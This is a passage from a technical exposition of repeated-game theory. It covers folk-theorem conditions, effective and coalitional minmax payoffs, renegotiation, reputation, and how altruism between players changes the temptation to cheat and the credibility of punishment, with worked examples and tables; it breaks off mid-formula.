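The matching game is an extreme case, and the theorem does not require the set of payoffs to have as many dimensions as there are players. Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994) point out in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games* that an equilibrium only has to deter players who deviate one at a time. The critical case involves one player who cheats and another who then refuses to punish. If their payoffs always move together, no arrangement can make the second player prefer punishing the first to being punished itself. Such an arrangement exists as long as no two players have payoffs that always move together.

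Their condition is that no two players have equivalent utilities, meaning that one player's payoffs can't be turned into the other's by changing the scale and adding a constant. This is a weak requirement. Suppose two players rank three outcomes the same way, but one values them at 10, 5 and 0 and the other at 10, 6 and 0. Staying at the middle outcome gives them 5 and 6, while alternating between the best and the worst gives them about 5 each. Switching from the first pattern to the second lowers the second player's average payoff by about 1 and leaves the first player's about the same, so even players with the same ranking of outcomes can be rewarded and punished separately.

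Three players who divide a fixed sum of money also meet the condition, because no two of them rank the possible divisions the same way. They don't meet Fudenberg and Maskin's requirement, because any two shares determine the third, so their payoffs have only two dimensions.

Given the condition, Abreu and colleagues show that the players can find one pattern of play for each player, under which that player does worse than it does under anyone else's pattern. After player i cheats, the others minmax i for one period and then continue with probability q in each further period. When the minmaxing ends, everyone moves to i's own pattern. If b is the highest payoff that i could ever get in one period, x is what i gets in its own pattern, and the minmax payoff is set at 0, then q must satisfy

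b < x × (1 + 1/(1−q)).

The term 1/(1−q) is the expected length of the minmaxing. With b = 10 and x = 2, this length must be more than four periods, so q must be above 3/4. The other players carry out the punishment because any player who fails to do so is moved from i's pattern to their own.

Unlike most of the measures of shared payoffs, this condition does not change when payoffs are rescaled. It fails for two players exactly when the correlation between their payoffs across outcomes is 1, so for very patient players a correlation of 0.999 has the same consequences as a correlation of −1.

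Abreu and colleagues also prove that the condition is necessary in any game where no two players can be held to their lowest attainable payoffs at the same time. Where aligned players can be held to those payoffs together, the folk theorem may hold even if they want exactly the same thing. Two-player games therefore need no condition, because the two players can hold each other to those payoffs simultaneously.

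### What a group with identical aims can be held to

If some players do have equivalent utilities, the minmax payoff is the wrong floor. Wen (1994), in *The "Folk Theorem" for Repeated Games with Complete Information*, replaced it with the effective minmax payoff. To find it for player i, let the players choose the actions that are worst for i, but allow any one of the players whose utilities are equivalent to i's, including i, to change its own action:

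effective minmax of i = min over all action profiles a of [ max over players j aligned with i, and over j's actions a′, of u_i(a′, a_−j) ],

where a_−j stands for everyone's action except j's. Patient players can sustain a feasible combination of payoffs if it gives each player more than this, and no equilibrium gives any player less. Benoît and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, give the reason: an aligned player won't take any action that is too harmful to i, because the action would harm that player as well. In the matching game the effective minmax is 1/4 if the players can randomise.

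A two-player example from Yoon (2003), in *The effective minimax value of asynchronously repeated games*, shows how the calculation goes. Both players get the same payoff in every cell:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 3 | 1 |
| **D** | 2 | 0 |

The column player can hold the row player to a payoff of 1 by choosing R. But the column player has no reason to stay at R, since L gives both players a higher payoff.

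The effective minmax is the payoff from the best change of action by a single player, at the starting point where that payoff is lowest. Here that starting point is (D, R), where both players get 0. The row player can raise this only to 1 by moving to U, while the column player can raise it to 2 for both of them by moving to L. Every other starting point either gives both players 3 already or lets one of them reach 3 alone, so the effective minmax is 2. Benoît and Krishna note that in two-player games, using the effective minmax instead of the ordinary one does not change which payoffs are possible. In this game, the column player's ordinary minmax is already 2, and both players always get the same payoff.

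The order of moves also matters when payoffs are identical. Lagunoff and Matsui show that if the players take turns to move, patient players always end up with the best payoff, here 3. A player can switch to its part of the best outcome and stay there for the partner to see. Yoon proves that the order of moves does not affect the folk theorem's floor if no two players have equivalent utilities.

### How much patience a small conflict requires

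Taken literally, these results imply that a tiny difference between players' payoffs can make much harsher punishments possible. Suppose that each player's payoff in the three-player matching game differs from the common payoff by at most ε, and that no two players have equivalent utilities. When ε is zero, nobody can be pushed below 1/4, but for any positive ε the folk theorem applies in full, and patient enough players can push each other down to about 0.

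The catch is in "patient enough". Fudenberg and Maskin's argument, slightly extended, puts a limit on what players can do at a given δ. Let w now be the lowest average payoff that any player gets in any equilibrium. In the equilibrium where somebody gets w, some player can still secure 1/4 − ε today and at least w afterwards. That player's equilibrium payoff must therefore be at least (1−δ)(1/4 − ε) + δw. It may not be the player who gets w, but no two players' payoffs ever differ by more than 2ε. So

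w ≥ (1−δ)(1/4 − ε) + δw − 2ε, which gives w ≥ 1/4 − ε − 2ε/(1−δ).

| Lowest possible payoff is at least | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.01 | 0.04 | no limit from this argument | no limit from this argument |
| ε = 0.001 | 0.229 | 0.049 | no limit from this argument |
| ε = 0.0001 | 0.248 | 0.230 | 0.050 |

The floor returns to 1/4, its value in the game with identical payoffs, as the conflict shrinks with δ fixed (down a column), but it disappears as patience grows with the conflict fixed (along a row). The δ needed for the harshest punishments tends to 1 as the conflict vanishes.

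If δ is the probability of another period, the expected number of periods is 1/(1−δ). The last term in the formula is then the largest expected difference between two players' total payoffs. This difference limits how much the players can reward a punisher without also rewarding the cheat. A per-period difference in payoffs worth a thousandth of the stakes is negligible over ten periods but substantial over a thousand.

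The folk theorem establishes only that some δ below 1 is high enough. Under stronger assumptions, *Nash and Perfect Equilibria of Discounted Repeated Games* gives an easily computed value of δ for equilibria that hold a player exactly to its minmax payoff.

Players may also know that they are patient without knowing how patient. Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, require the same strategies to be optimal at every sufficiently high δ. This requirement is hard to meet when a punishment works only if the punishers are unpredictable. A punisher will randomise between two actions only if later rewards exactly offset any difference in the actions' current payoffs, and the size of the rewards needed depends on δ. If players observe all past actions, a folk theorem still holds, but with a different minmax payoff, calculated by letting punishers randomise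 only between actions that give them the same current payoff. The coin tosses in the matching game meet this condition.

### Players who can deviate together

So far each player has decided alone whether to go along with a punishment. Players who can talk and want nearly the same thing might instead agree to call it off. *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (Ali and Liu, 2026) examines whether threats survive this possibility. A plan specifies what everyone does after every history of play. A group blocks the plan if it can change its members' current actions so that every member gains, given what the plan prescribes afterwards. A plan is a perfect coalitional equilibrium if no group would block it after any history.

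They compare two games that differ in a single cell, where ε is a small positive number:

| | U, L | U, R | D, L | D, R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Full alignment** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Slight conflict** | 1, 1 | −ε, ε | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The comparison shows which threats are credible. It doesn't test whether punishment can overcome temptation, because neither player is tempted to leave (U, L), which is already a stage-game equilibrium in both games. If players can only deviate alone, the bad outcome (D, R) is also an equilibrium of both games, so they could credibly threaten to play it for ever.

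With full alignment, that threat fails Ali and Liu's test at every δ. Let w be the lowest payoff in any perfect coalitional equilibrium. The pair can always switch to (U, L) today, for a payoff of 1 now and at least w later. An equilibrium with payoff w therefore requires w ≥ (1−δ) + δw, so w must be 1 and only the efficient outcome remains.

When payoffs conflict slightly, patient players can be held to payoffs close to 0. A joint deviation needs both players' consent, so the plan needs to make only one of them refuse. In Ali and Liu's plans, each group has a scapegoat. If the group deviates, the other players punish the scapegoat as if it had acted alone, and the rest of the group is not punished. Suppose that player 1 is already at its lowest payoff and would willingly switch to (U, L), while player 2 is doing slightly better than its own lowest payoff. Player 2 would lose that advantage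 by joining in, and if it is patient, the loss outweighs the gain of up to 1 today. When payoffs are identical, both players reach their lowest payoff together, so neither has an advantage to lose.

The advantage can't exceed 2ε per period, so by the same argument as in the matching game, the lowest payoff is at least 1 − 2ε/(1−δ). At ε = 0.001, this bound is 0.98 when δ = 0.9 and 0.8 when δ = 0.99. Players with nearly identical interests are therefore close to the fully aligned case unless they are extremely patient, although the two games fall into different classes under Ali and Liu's theorem about patient players.

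Their general result is a folk theorem with another floor. Wen allows any one of the players with equivalent utilities to respond to a punishment, while Ali and Liu allow all of them to respond together:

| Game | Ordinary minmax | Effective minmax (Wen) | Coalitional minmax (Ali and Liu) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-player matching | 0 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Yoon's two-player game | 1 for row, 2 for column | 2 | 3 |
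| Full alignment | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Slight conflict | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If no two players have equivalent utilities and punishments don't rely on randomising, the three floors coincide. Deterring groups is then no harder than deterring individuals, if the players are patient enough.

### Why shared punishments fail

Grim trigger in the donation game punishes both players equally. Ali and Liu show that plans like this, in which the players always act alike, fail their test in any prisoner's dilemma. During the punishment both players get 0, but they would each get 2 by helping each other just once. Neither has anything to lose by doing so, since the plan can't treat one worse than the other afterwards. In effect, symmetric punishment turns the rest of the game into a common-interest game. The players would abandon any payoff below 2, so no threat remains to stop each of them from refusing to help.

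Punishments that treat the players differently can solve the problem. Suppose a cheat must help for one period while its partner refuses, after which both go back to helping. If the cheat doesn't comply, the punishment starts again. If δ is at least 1/3, the cheat accepts a payoff of −1 for one period to regain cooperation. The same δ is enough to deter the initial cheating, so the threshold is no higher than for grim trigger. The partner gets 3 during the punishment, the highest payoff in the game, so it has no reason to join the cheat in calling it off. In the chore version of the server game, making the cheat do all the checking works the same way.

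This matters for the claim that near-identical interests make punishment more effective. In Conitzer and Oesterheld's game of two agents who each supply part of a service, a threat to revert to the lowest quality sustained a highest quality of N at a δ of only 1/(N + 1). That threat fails Ali and Liu's test because both agents would rather return to the highest quality together. Since the agents' payoffs never differ by more than the bonus of 4, the earlier reasoning implies that a threat that passes the test can lower a player's average payoff by at most 4/(1−δ), however large N is. Cheating gains 1 once, so deterring it requires 4δ/(1−δ) to be at least 1−δ, which rules out any δ below about 0.17 at every N. With such threats, the required patience no longer falls to zero as the agents' interests converge.

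### Renegotiation

Ali and Liu's players can agree on what to do now, but they take the plan for later periods as given. Farrell and Maskin's renegotiation-proofness (1989) is based on the idea that players can replace the whole remaining plan with another that they all prefer. When payoffs are identical, both tests leave only the efficient outcome. In the donation game, both rule out permanent mutual refusal as a credible threat. One period of one-sided help also survives renegotiation, because no feasible pattern of play would give both the cheat and its partner more.

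They differ in the game with a slight conflict. If the players can renegotiate everything, they will agree to play (U, L) for ever, which is an equilibrium and gives both of them more than any other outcome. Strong renegotiation-proofness, the more demanding version of Farrell and Maskin's test, therefore selects the efficient outcome there too. The scapegoat refuses to cooperate only because it expects the old plan to remain in force after a joint deviation. That expectation seems hard to sustain when two players can talk freely about the future and agree on what is best. It is easier to defend in larger groups, where those who deviate together can't change what everyone else plans to do.

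Payments within a group can also align its members' interests. Ali and Liu show that if everyone can see the payments, a plan can still split the group by basing the punishment on who paid whom. If the payments are secret, members can share the gains from a deviation without revealing whom to punish, and the group becomes hard to deter even if its members' own payoffs conflict.

### Shared interests and bad equilibria

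Players with a common interest can still be in a bad equilibrium if they can't deviate together, as in the game from Aumann and Sorin with payoffs of 2 and 1. Making each player slightly unsure whether the other is rational can rule out such an equilibrium, but whether it does depends on which kinds of irrationality the players consider possible. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that in a long two-player game, a tiny probability of a suitably chosen irrational opponent can support almost any payoffs above the minmax.

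Aumann and Sorin found a set of beliefs that does lead to efficiency. Their theorem covers two-player games with common interests in their weaker sense, where the players need only agree on which outcome is best. Each player believes there is a small chance that the other follows a fixed rule based only on the last few moves, and the possible rules include every rule of the form "always play this action". If the game is long, or discounting is slight, every equilibrium in which the players don't randomise gives them close to the best payoffs.

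The theorem holds because a player in a bad equilibrium could imitate a rule that always plays its part of the best outcome. The partner would try to work out which rule it was facing, and would end up playing its own part. The rules need short memories because the partner must be willing to experiment. If the other player might be following a rule that punishes a single deviation forever, the partner might prefer to stay in a bad equilibrium. The theorem also fails if randomisation is allowed, even in a game with the payoffs of Ali and Liu's fully aligned example.

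Evans and Thomas (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment*, look for a kind of opponent whose mere possibility guarantees efficiency, whatever else the players believe. They define common interests as Aumann and Sorin do, so the players may disagree about every outcome except the best one. They also assume no discounting, so players care only about their long-run average payoff.

Friendly opponents turn out not to be enough. For any rule that eventually cooperates, there is a nasty double that behaves identically as long as the partner sticks to a given bad pattern, but minmaxes the partner for ever after any departure from it. If the partner thinks the double much more likely than the friendly rule, nothing it sees along the bad pattern will change its mind, and it never dares to depart. Evans and Thomas illustrate what friendly opponents can achieve with this game:

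| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 8 | −2, −1 |
| **B** | −1, −6 | 0, 0 |

Both players do best at (T, L). Yet if the possible opponents include only rules that stop short of full punishment, then under some beliefs the players can end up with almost any feasible payoffs above 0 for the row player and 1 for the column player.

Efficiency requires a "draconian" opponent, one prepared to minmax some partners almost all of the time. An opponent that punishes forever after one offence is draconian, but one that relents every tenth period to see whether its partner will cooperate is not, because it punishes at most 90% of the time. Being draconian isn't sufficient, since an opponent that punishes regardless of what its partner does gives no reason to cooperate. Evans and Thomas construct a rule that is sufficient in games where randomising doesn't lower the minmax payoff. An opponent following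 this rule plays its part of the best outcome until its partner fails to do the same, then punishes for long enough to bring the partner's average payoff close to zero before offering cooperation again. If the best payoff is 1 and the minmax payoff is 0, a failure in period 10 leads to 91 periods of punishment, and a failure in period 100 leads to 9,901.

A partner facing this rule gets nothing in the long run unless it eventually cooperates for good. Even if it thinks a friendly response is unlikely, it has so little to lose that trying cooperation is worthwhile. If there is any positive probability of such an opponent, every equilibrium is approximately efficient.

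The result depends heavily on the assumption of no discounting, since players who discount would give little weight to most of a punishment lasting thousands of periods. Evans and Thomas say their construction fails when both players discount equally, and they leave open whether another version would succeed. They showed earlier that, under discounting, a player who is much more patient than its partner can get close to its best payoff, though the partner may get less.

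## Models of how sharing payoffs changes temptation and threat

The size of the temptation hardly matters to very patient players, but it does to everyone else. Both the temptation and the loss from punishment can shrink as players put more weight on each other's payoffs. Bernheim and Stark saw the difficulty this creates for families. Altruists treat each other fairly well even without an agreement, so dropping the agreement is a weak threat, and it may be the worst they can credibly make. They added that people may see an altruist as a "softy" and not take the threats seriously.

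In Povey's terms, the temptation effect of altruism favours cooperation, while the willingness and severity effects work against it. The net effect depends on the game. When players' payoffs almost coincide, they need no threats to cooperate in the donation game, but they need a moderate δ in a model by Nakao. In Povey's own model, no δ below 1 is high enough to sustain cooperation between such players.

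### Cheating that costs the partner more than it gains

In the donation game with a sharing weight of α, the temptation to refuse is 1 − 4α and reverting to mutual refusal costs each player 2 per period. The minimum δ is therefore

δ = (1 − 4α) / (3 − 4α).

By this formula, the threshold is 0.33 at α = 0, 0.23 at α = 0.1, 0.09 at α = 0.2 and 0 at α = 1/4, above which the players need no threat. *Kinship can hinder cooperation in heterogeneous populations* (2023) has an equivalent formula for relatives, with the degree of relatedness in place of α/(1−α).

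The same thing happens in many other games. Suppose that cheating gains the cheat G and costs its partner H. With a sharing weight of α, the temptation is (1−α)G − αH, which reaches zero at

α = G / (G + H).

This threshold is below 1/2 whenever cheating harms the partner more than it benefits the cheat. If the players have finitely many actions and every unilateral departure from the best outcome lowers the total payoff, the temptation to depart disappears before α reaches 1/2. Players with nearly shared payoffs then have only a coordination problem.

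In the donation game, the temptation to cheat and the willingness to punish disappear at the same degree of payoff sharing, but in other games one can disappear before the other. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, a selfish player gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator and 1 by defecting against a defector. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) associates the first gain with greed and the second with fear, and shows that their relative size determines whether a more altruistic opponent makes cooperation more or less attractive when the game is played once.

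Their relative size also matters for threats. When α is between 1/5 and 2/5 in this prisoner's dilemma, a player would still rather defect against a cooperator but would rather cooperate with a defector. Mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium, so the players lose their usual threat but are still tempted to defect. This looks like the trouble that Bernheim and Stark described, except that the stage game now has another equilibrium, in which one player defects and the other cooperates. The players can threaten to make a cheat the cooperator, which is the worse role. With this threat, the minimum δ is (2 − 5α)/(5 − 10α), which falls from 1/3 at α = 1/5 to zero at α = 2/5.

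Altruism can hinder cooperation more when one player's help is worth more than the other's. Suppose Ann's help is worth 5 to Ben, Ben's help is worth 2 to Ann, and helping costs either of them 1. At α = 1/4, Ann wants to help Ben unconditionally because he gains so much, while Ben gains 0.25 by refusing to help her. Reverting to the stage-game equilibrium doesn't punish Ben, because Ann still helps him. *Kinship can hinder cooperation in heterogeneous populations* concludes that, in such cases, one player always helps and the other never does in the most cooperative subgame-perfect equilibrium.

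That seems too pessimistic if Ann is at all patient. Suppose that after Ben refuses, both refuse for one period and then go back to helping, but restart the punishment if Ann gives in and helps. Ann is reluctant to punish because giving in would gain her 0.5 today, but it would also delay mutual help, which is worth 1.75 to her, by a period. She will therefore hold out if δ is at least 2/7, and the threat is then more than enough to deter Ben.

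### Players who choose how much to give

In the donation game, a player can only help or refuse. *Can Altruism Hinder Cooperation?* (Nakao 2008) instead lets two players choose how much to give each other. A gift of a is worth a to the receiver and costs the giver c(a). The marginal cost, c′(a), starts at zero and rises with the size of the gift.

A selfish player gives nothing. A player with a sharing weight of α gives until

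c′(a) = α / (1 − α),

whereas the best gift for the pair is the one at which c′(a) = 1. So without an agreement, the players give too little at every α below 1/2, but they give more as α rises. Nakao assumes that a pair who agree on larger gifts punish cheating by Nash reversion, which means going back to the gifts they would make without an agreement.

The case where the gift costs a²/2 is easy to work out. The best gift is 1, and players give x = α/(1−α) without an agreement. Cheating on the best gift gains (1−α)(1−x)²/2, and reversion costs (1−x)²/2 per period. The minimum δ is therefore

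δ = (1 − α) / (2 − α).

This threshold falls from 1/2 for selfish players towards 1/3 as the payoffs converge. It is the same for a cost of a² as for a²/2, but with a cost of a⁴ it rises before it falls. Nakao plots curves for a² and a⁴. The following values are calculated from his formulas for the best gift.

| α | Minimum δ, cost a²/2 | Surplus reached without threats, cost a²/2 | Minimum δ, cost a⁴ | Surplus reached without threats, cost a⁴ |
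|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0% | 0.25 | 0% |
| 0.05 | 0.49 | 10% | 0.35 | 49% |
| 0.2 | 0.44 | 44% | 0.37 | 79% |
| 0.4 | 0.38 | 89% | 0.35 | 97% |
| 0.49 | 0.34 | 99.8% | 0.34 | almost 100% |

When the cost is a⁴, small gifts have almost no cost, so even a slight concern for the other player leads to fairly large gifts. At α = 0.05, the players reach half of the possible surplus without an agreement. They therefore lose only about half as much from reversion as selfish players do, while their temptation is just a fifth lower.

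Nakao's general condition is that a little more altruism raises the minimum δ if and only if it reduces the loss from punishment by a larger percentage than it reduces the temptation. He proves that introducing a little altruism among selfish players always has this effect if the marginal cost curve is flat at zero. For a cost of a to the power l, that means any l above 2. He sees apparent support in studies of group lending, in which closely connected borrowers defaulted more often.

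Both thresholds in the table approach 1/3, which is not a coincidence. Let d be the gap between the best gift and the gift that players make without an agreement. Near full sharing, d is small. A player's own preferences are at their peak at the smaller gift, so cutting the gift from the best level gains it only about

(1 − α) c″ d² / 2,

where c″ is the slope of the marginal cost at the best gift. The pair's surplus is at its peak at the best gift, so if both players fall short of it by d, each loses about

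c″ d² / 2.

As α approaches 1/2, the temptation and the loss shrink at the same rate, and the ratio of temptation to loss approaches 1 − α, or 1/2. The minimum δ therefore approaches 1/3 for any cost function whose marginal cost is rising at the best gift. When α is exactly 1/2, the players make the best gift even without the threat of punishment, so the minimum δ drops to zero.

This jump matters less if the players will accept slightly less than the full surplus. Suppose the cost is a²/2 and they settle for gifts of 0.9 instead of 1, which still gives them 99% of the surplus. They will make gifts of this size without any threat once α reaches about 0.47, so the threshold falls to zero before payoffs fully coincide. Players who insist on the full surplus still need a δ of about 1/3.

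Nakao follows Bernheim and Stark in considering only Nash reversion, and the finding that altruism hinders cooperation depends on this choice. With a cost of a⁴ and α = 0.2, reversion deters cheating only if δ is at least 0.37. Suppose instead that after any cheating both players give nothing for one period and then return to the best gifts, and that the punishment restarts if either gives something during that period. Both would like to give a little during the punishment, but a δ of at least 0.13 is enough to stop them and to deter the original cheating. The altruists then need less patience than selfish players, who need a δ of at least 0.25 and have no harsher punishment available because reversion already holds them to their minmax payoff.

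A milder version works near full sharing. With a cost of a²/2 and α of at least 1/3, the players can punish cheating by cutting their gifts for one period to 2x − 1, which is twice as far below the best gift as x, the gift they would make without an agreement. This requires a δ of at least (1−α)/4, which approaches 1/8 as sharing becomes complete, compared with 1/3 under Nash reversion. One objection is that both players would rather call off the punishment, but this also applies to Nash reversion.

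### Cheating that costs the group almost nothing

Povey's model is set on an island where people finish their bottles of beer one at a time. Each can walk to the bin or throw the bottle into somebody else's garden. A thrown bottle does 1 unit of harm to the garden's owner and saves the thrower a walk worth π, which varies at random between 0 and 1 and is visible to everyone. There are infinitely many islanders and each has only one turn, so nobody can cheat twice, but everyone who comes later can throw a bottle into a past offender's garden.

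Povey's weight on other people's payoffs, θ, equals α/(1−α), so payoffs are fully shared at θ = 1. An islander who fears no punishment throws the bottle if π is greater than θ. Since π is never above 1, the group does best if nobody ever throws a bottle.

The hardest islander to deter is one who faces the longest walk. Throwing gains this islander 1 − θ. If the later drinkers punish by Nash reversion, they throw their bottles at the offender whenever π is above θ. Each bottle that lands costs the offender 1, less the value θπ that the offender puts on the thrower's saved walk. If every value of π is equally likely, the expected loss per period is

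∫ (1 − θπ) dπ from θ to 1 = (1 − θ)² (2 + θ) / 2.

The loss has two factors of 1 − θ because altruism weakens the punishment in two ways. The later drinkers want to throw in only a fraction 1 − θ of periods, which is the willingness effect. When they do throw, the offender minds less, because θπ is close to 1. This is the severity effect. Temptation has only one factor of 1 − θ, so it shrinks more slowly than the threat. For Nash reversion to deter everyone, δ must be at least

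δ = 2 / (4 − θ − θ²),

which rises from 1/2 for selfish islanders to 1 as altruism becomes complete.

Povey also works out the harshest punishment that the islanders would carry out. They can agree to throw bottles at an offender even when they would rather walk, because anyone who refuses becomes the next target. He proves that when the values of π are spread evenly enough, as they are here, the harshest such plan uses the same cut-off for π in every period. The thresholds below are calculated from his equations, but the lowest value in the last column, at θ of about 0.42, is his own result.

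| θ | α | Minimum δ, Nash reversion | Minimum δ, harshest credible punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| 0.99 | 0.497 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

With the harshest punishment, a moderate amount of altruism helps. But Povey proves that for every δ below 1 and every continuous distribution of π that extends up to 1, the efficient outcome cannot be sustained when θ is close enough to 1. Threatening the punishers doesn't solve the problem, because they too are hard to threaten. At θ = 0.9 and δ = 0.79, for example, the threat only lowers the level of π above which they throw bottles from 0.9 to 0.84.

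Ill will does less damage in this model. If δ is above 2/3, the efficient outcome can be sustained at any degree of malevolence, because islanders who hate each other are eager to punish and hate being punished when it benefits someone else. For a fixed θ below 1, a high enough δ also restores efficiency, as one would expect from the folk theorem. As in the three-player matching game, the result depends on whether patience or agreement is closer to its limit.

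The theorem requires that all the islanders have the same θ, that they see every value of π and every throw, and that bottles are the only means of punishment. It also requires that the islanders never let an offender off, although they might all prefer to.

The most important assumption, however, is that π ranges up to 1. Throwing a bottle when π is 0.99 harms the group by only 0.01, yet Povey counts the outcome as efficient only if the islanders can deter even this. If π never exceeded 0.9, islanders with a θ above 0.9 would never want to throw a bottle, and the model would behave like the donation game.

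### How much efficiency is at stake

In *The Limits to Altruism*, Povey (2018) presents his theorem alongside one he credits to Bernheim and Stark, under which the Nash equilibrium outcome of a repeated game comes arbitrarily close to efficiency as altruism becomes perfect. The two theorems are compatible because islanders who are almost fully altruistic throw a bottle only when the walk is almost as bad as the damage. Without any punishment, and with every π equally likely, the group's expected loss per period is (1−θ)²/2, compared with 1/2 for selfish islanders. At θ = 0.9, the loss is 1% of what it would be if the islanders were selfish.

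Povey argues that the loss need not be negligible at intermediate levels of altruism. To see how large it can be, take δ = 0.4, which is too low for full efficiency at any θ below 1, and let the islanders use the best punishments available. Calculated from his equations, the losses are:

| θ | Share of periods in which somebody throws a bottle | Expected loss per period |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.056 |
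| 0.4 | 7% | 0.002 |
| 0.65 | 21% | 0.022 |
| 0.9 | 9% | 0.004 |

Raising θ from 0.4 to 0.65 makes the expected loss almost ten times larger, so more altruism does harm over this range. Even at 0.65, though, the loss is less than half of what selfish islanders suffer under their own best punishments, and about 4% of what they would suffer with no punishment. The loss also peaks well short of nearly shared payoffs.

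In a 1989 passage that Povey quotes, Stark compares altruism to bread dough, which rises only gradually, so a group building up altruism may have to pass through a stage at which everyone is worse off before it reaches the high levels that help. He suggests that this may be one reason why many societies consist of self-interested people.

In Nakao's model, too, altruism reduces the surplus by less than the rise in the minimum δ suggests. With a cost of a⁴ and δ = 0.3, selfish players can sustain the best gifts, while players with α = 0.05 who rely on Nash reversion can't. But these players can sustain gifts 95% as large, which give them 99.6% of the surplus. At δ = 0.2, both pairs can sustain only smaller gifts. The selfish pair gets 99% of the surplus and the slightly altruistic pair gets 95%. So this much altruism raises the minimum δ for full efficiency by more than a third but lowers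 the surplus by only a few per cent.

### Punishing out of anger

The players in these models punish because of what will happen next if they don't, but people may also punish because they are angry. *Is altruism bad for cooperation?* (Hwang and Bowles, 2012) adds this motive to a public goods game that a group plays only once. Each of the n members chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which costs e²/2 and produces a benefit of φ for every member. The members then see each other's efforts and can harm one another at a cost to themselves.

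Each member cares about the others' payoffs for two reasons. One is unconditional goodwill, a, which can be negative. The other is reciprocity, which adds λ(2e − 1) to a member's feelings about someone who contributes e. This is positive for efforts above one half and negative for efforts below it. Members punish anyone for whom the sum of the two is negative, so a member can avoid punishment with an effort of

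e = (λ − a) / 2λ.

More goodwill lowers the contribution needed to avoid punishment. When a is between max{−λ, λ(1 − 2φ − 4λ)} and λ(1 − 2φ), members contribute just enough to avoid punishment, so an increase in everyone's goodwill makes them all contribute less.

Suppose there are ten members, with φ = 0.2 and λ = 0.3. By these formulas, each contributes an effort of 0.5 when goodwill is zero. As goodwill rises to 0.18, effort falls to 0.2, which is what selfish people with no fear of punishment would contribute. Each member's material payoff falls from 0.88 to 0.38. At that point goodwill exactly cancels the members' annoyance with each other, so they neither punish nor help. Effort rises again as goodwill increases further, but it is still below 0.4 when goodwill approaches 1, the highest value the model allows.

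This loss is much larger than the one in Povey's or Nakao's model. Hwang and Bowles show that the harmful range widens as reciprocity becomes stronger, because people then work harder to avoid punishment and so have more to lose when altruism weakens the threat. They find the same effect in a large group that includes selfish members, if enough of the others are both altruistic and reciprocal.

This result applies to players who put little or negative weight on each other's payoffs, not to players with nearly shared payoffs. The model divides a member's goodwill among all the others, so in the group of ten a goodwill of 0.18 puts a weight of only 0.02 on each other member's payoff. In a group of two, full contribution is best for the group only if φ is above 1/2. When it is, the harmful range lies entirely below a = 0, so more goodwill reduces contributions only between people who already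 dislike each other.

Hwang and Bowles mention several changes to the model that could reduce or remove the effect. Altruists might be angrier at free riders because they care about the people who lose out, and this could offset their reluctance to punish. If members could reward high contributors instead of punishing low ones, more altruism could not reduce contributions. The effect might also disappear if the altruists and the punishers were different people, though Hwang and Bowles did not analyse that case in detail. To support their assumption that altruists are reluctant to punish, they cite experiments in which more altruistic people spent less on punishment.

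*Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists* (Alger and Weibull, 2017) compares altruists, who care about others' payoffs as well as their own, with "moralists", who care about their own payoff and about what would happen if others acted as they do. Either motive can make cooperation harder to sustain in an infinitely repeated game, and morality can do so more than altruism. In coordination games, morality can eliminate inefficient equilibria, but altruism cannot. An altruist stays with a bad convention because leaving it unilaterally would hurt both players, whereas a moralist also considers what would happen if both left. Eliminating a bad equilibrium helps players who only need to coordinate, but players who also face a temptation to defect may lose an equilibrium they could have used as a threat.

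### Why the rates differ

The models that use a sharing weight can now be compared near α = 1/2, with Nash reversion as the punishment:

| | Temptation | Loss from punishment | Minimum δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game | zero once α reaches 1/4 | none needed | 0 |
| Nakao's gifts | shrinks like (1 − 2α)² | shrinks like (1 − 2α)² | approaches 1/3 |
| Povey's bottles | shrinks like 1 − 2α | shrinks like (1 − 2α)² | approaches 1 |

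The difference comes from the kinds of cheating that remain attractive. In the donation game, a player can cheat only by doing substantial damage, and someone who cares enough about the partner doesn't want to. Nakao's players can cheat by giving slightly less, which does little damage. Some temptation therefore remains at every α below 1/2, but it is proportionally no larger than the harm they do each other by reverting to slightly smaller gifts.

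In Povey's model, the temptation that matters comes on the worst day, when the walk to the bin is longest, but the punishment depends on what later islanders do on ordinary days, when they usually prefer to make the walk. An offender who gains a lot from one rare opportunity therefore has little to fear from later islanders. This seems the most worrying of the three patterns for people or agents who mostly agree, since their conflicts may well be rare and their partners may have few occasions to retaliate.

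Even so, the amount at stake near full sharing is the same in the two models where a threat is still necessary. With gifts that cost a²/2, and with bottles when every π is equally likely, the fraction of the possible gains that players lose if they use no punishment at all is

(1 − θ)², where θ = α/(1 − α).

The share of the gains that may depend on punishment is 25% at θ = 0.5, 1% at θ = 0.9 and 0.01% at θ = 0.99. In Povey's model, the players have almost nothing to gain from a threat when it is hardest to sustain. But at intermediate sharing, a quarter of the gains may still depend on punishment, and the players may already be reluctant to carry it out.

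These results also cover only the case where payoffs converge because each player gives more weight to the other's payoff. In Conitzer and Oesterheld's two-part service game, payoffs converge because the shared stakes grow, and with Nash reversion the minimum δ falls towards zero. Two pairs of players with equally close interests can therefore have very different threats available, depending on whether their interests are close because they care about each other or because their shared stakes are large.

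## Limits on the capacity to punish

Players in the models so far see every action, never reach a last period, and punish simply by withholding help or throwing a bottle. Real partners may have to give something up to punish, mistake bad luck for cheating, belong to a group too large to watch, or know when their dealings will end. These problems all limit the loss they can impose on a cheat. When partners' interests are closer, some of these problems become harmless and others get worse.

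### Paying to punish

Suppose a player can spend 1 to take 3 from a partner who has cheated, a kind of punishment that experimenters also offer to people in the laboratory. With a sharing weight of α, punishing lowers the punisher's utility by

(1 − α) × 1 + α × 3 = 1 + 2α,

and the cheat's by

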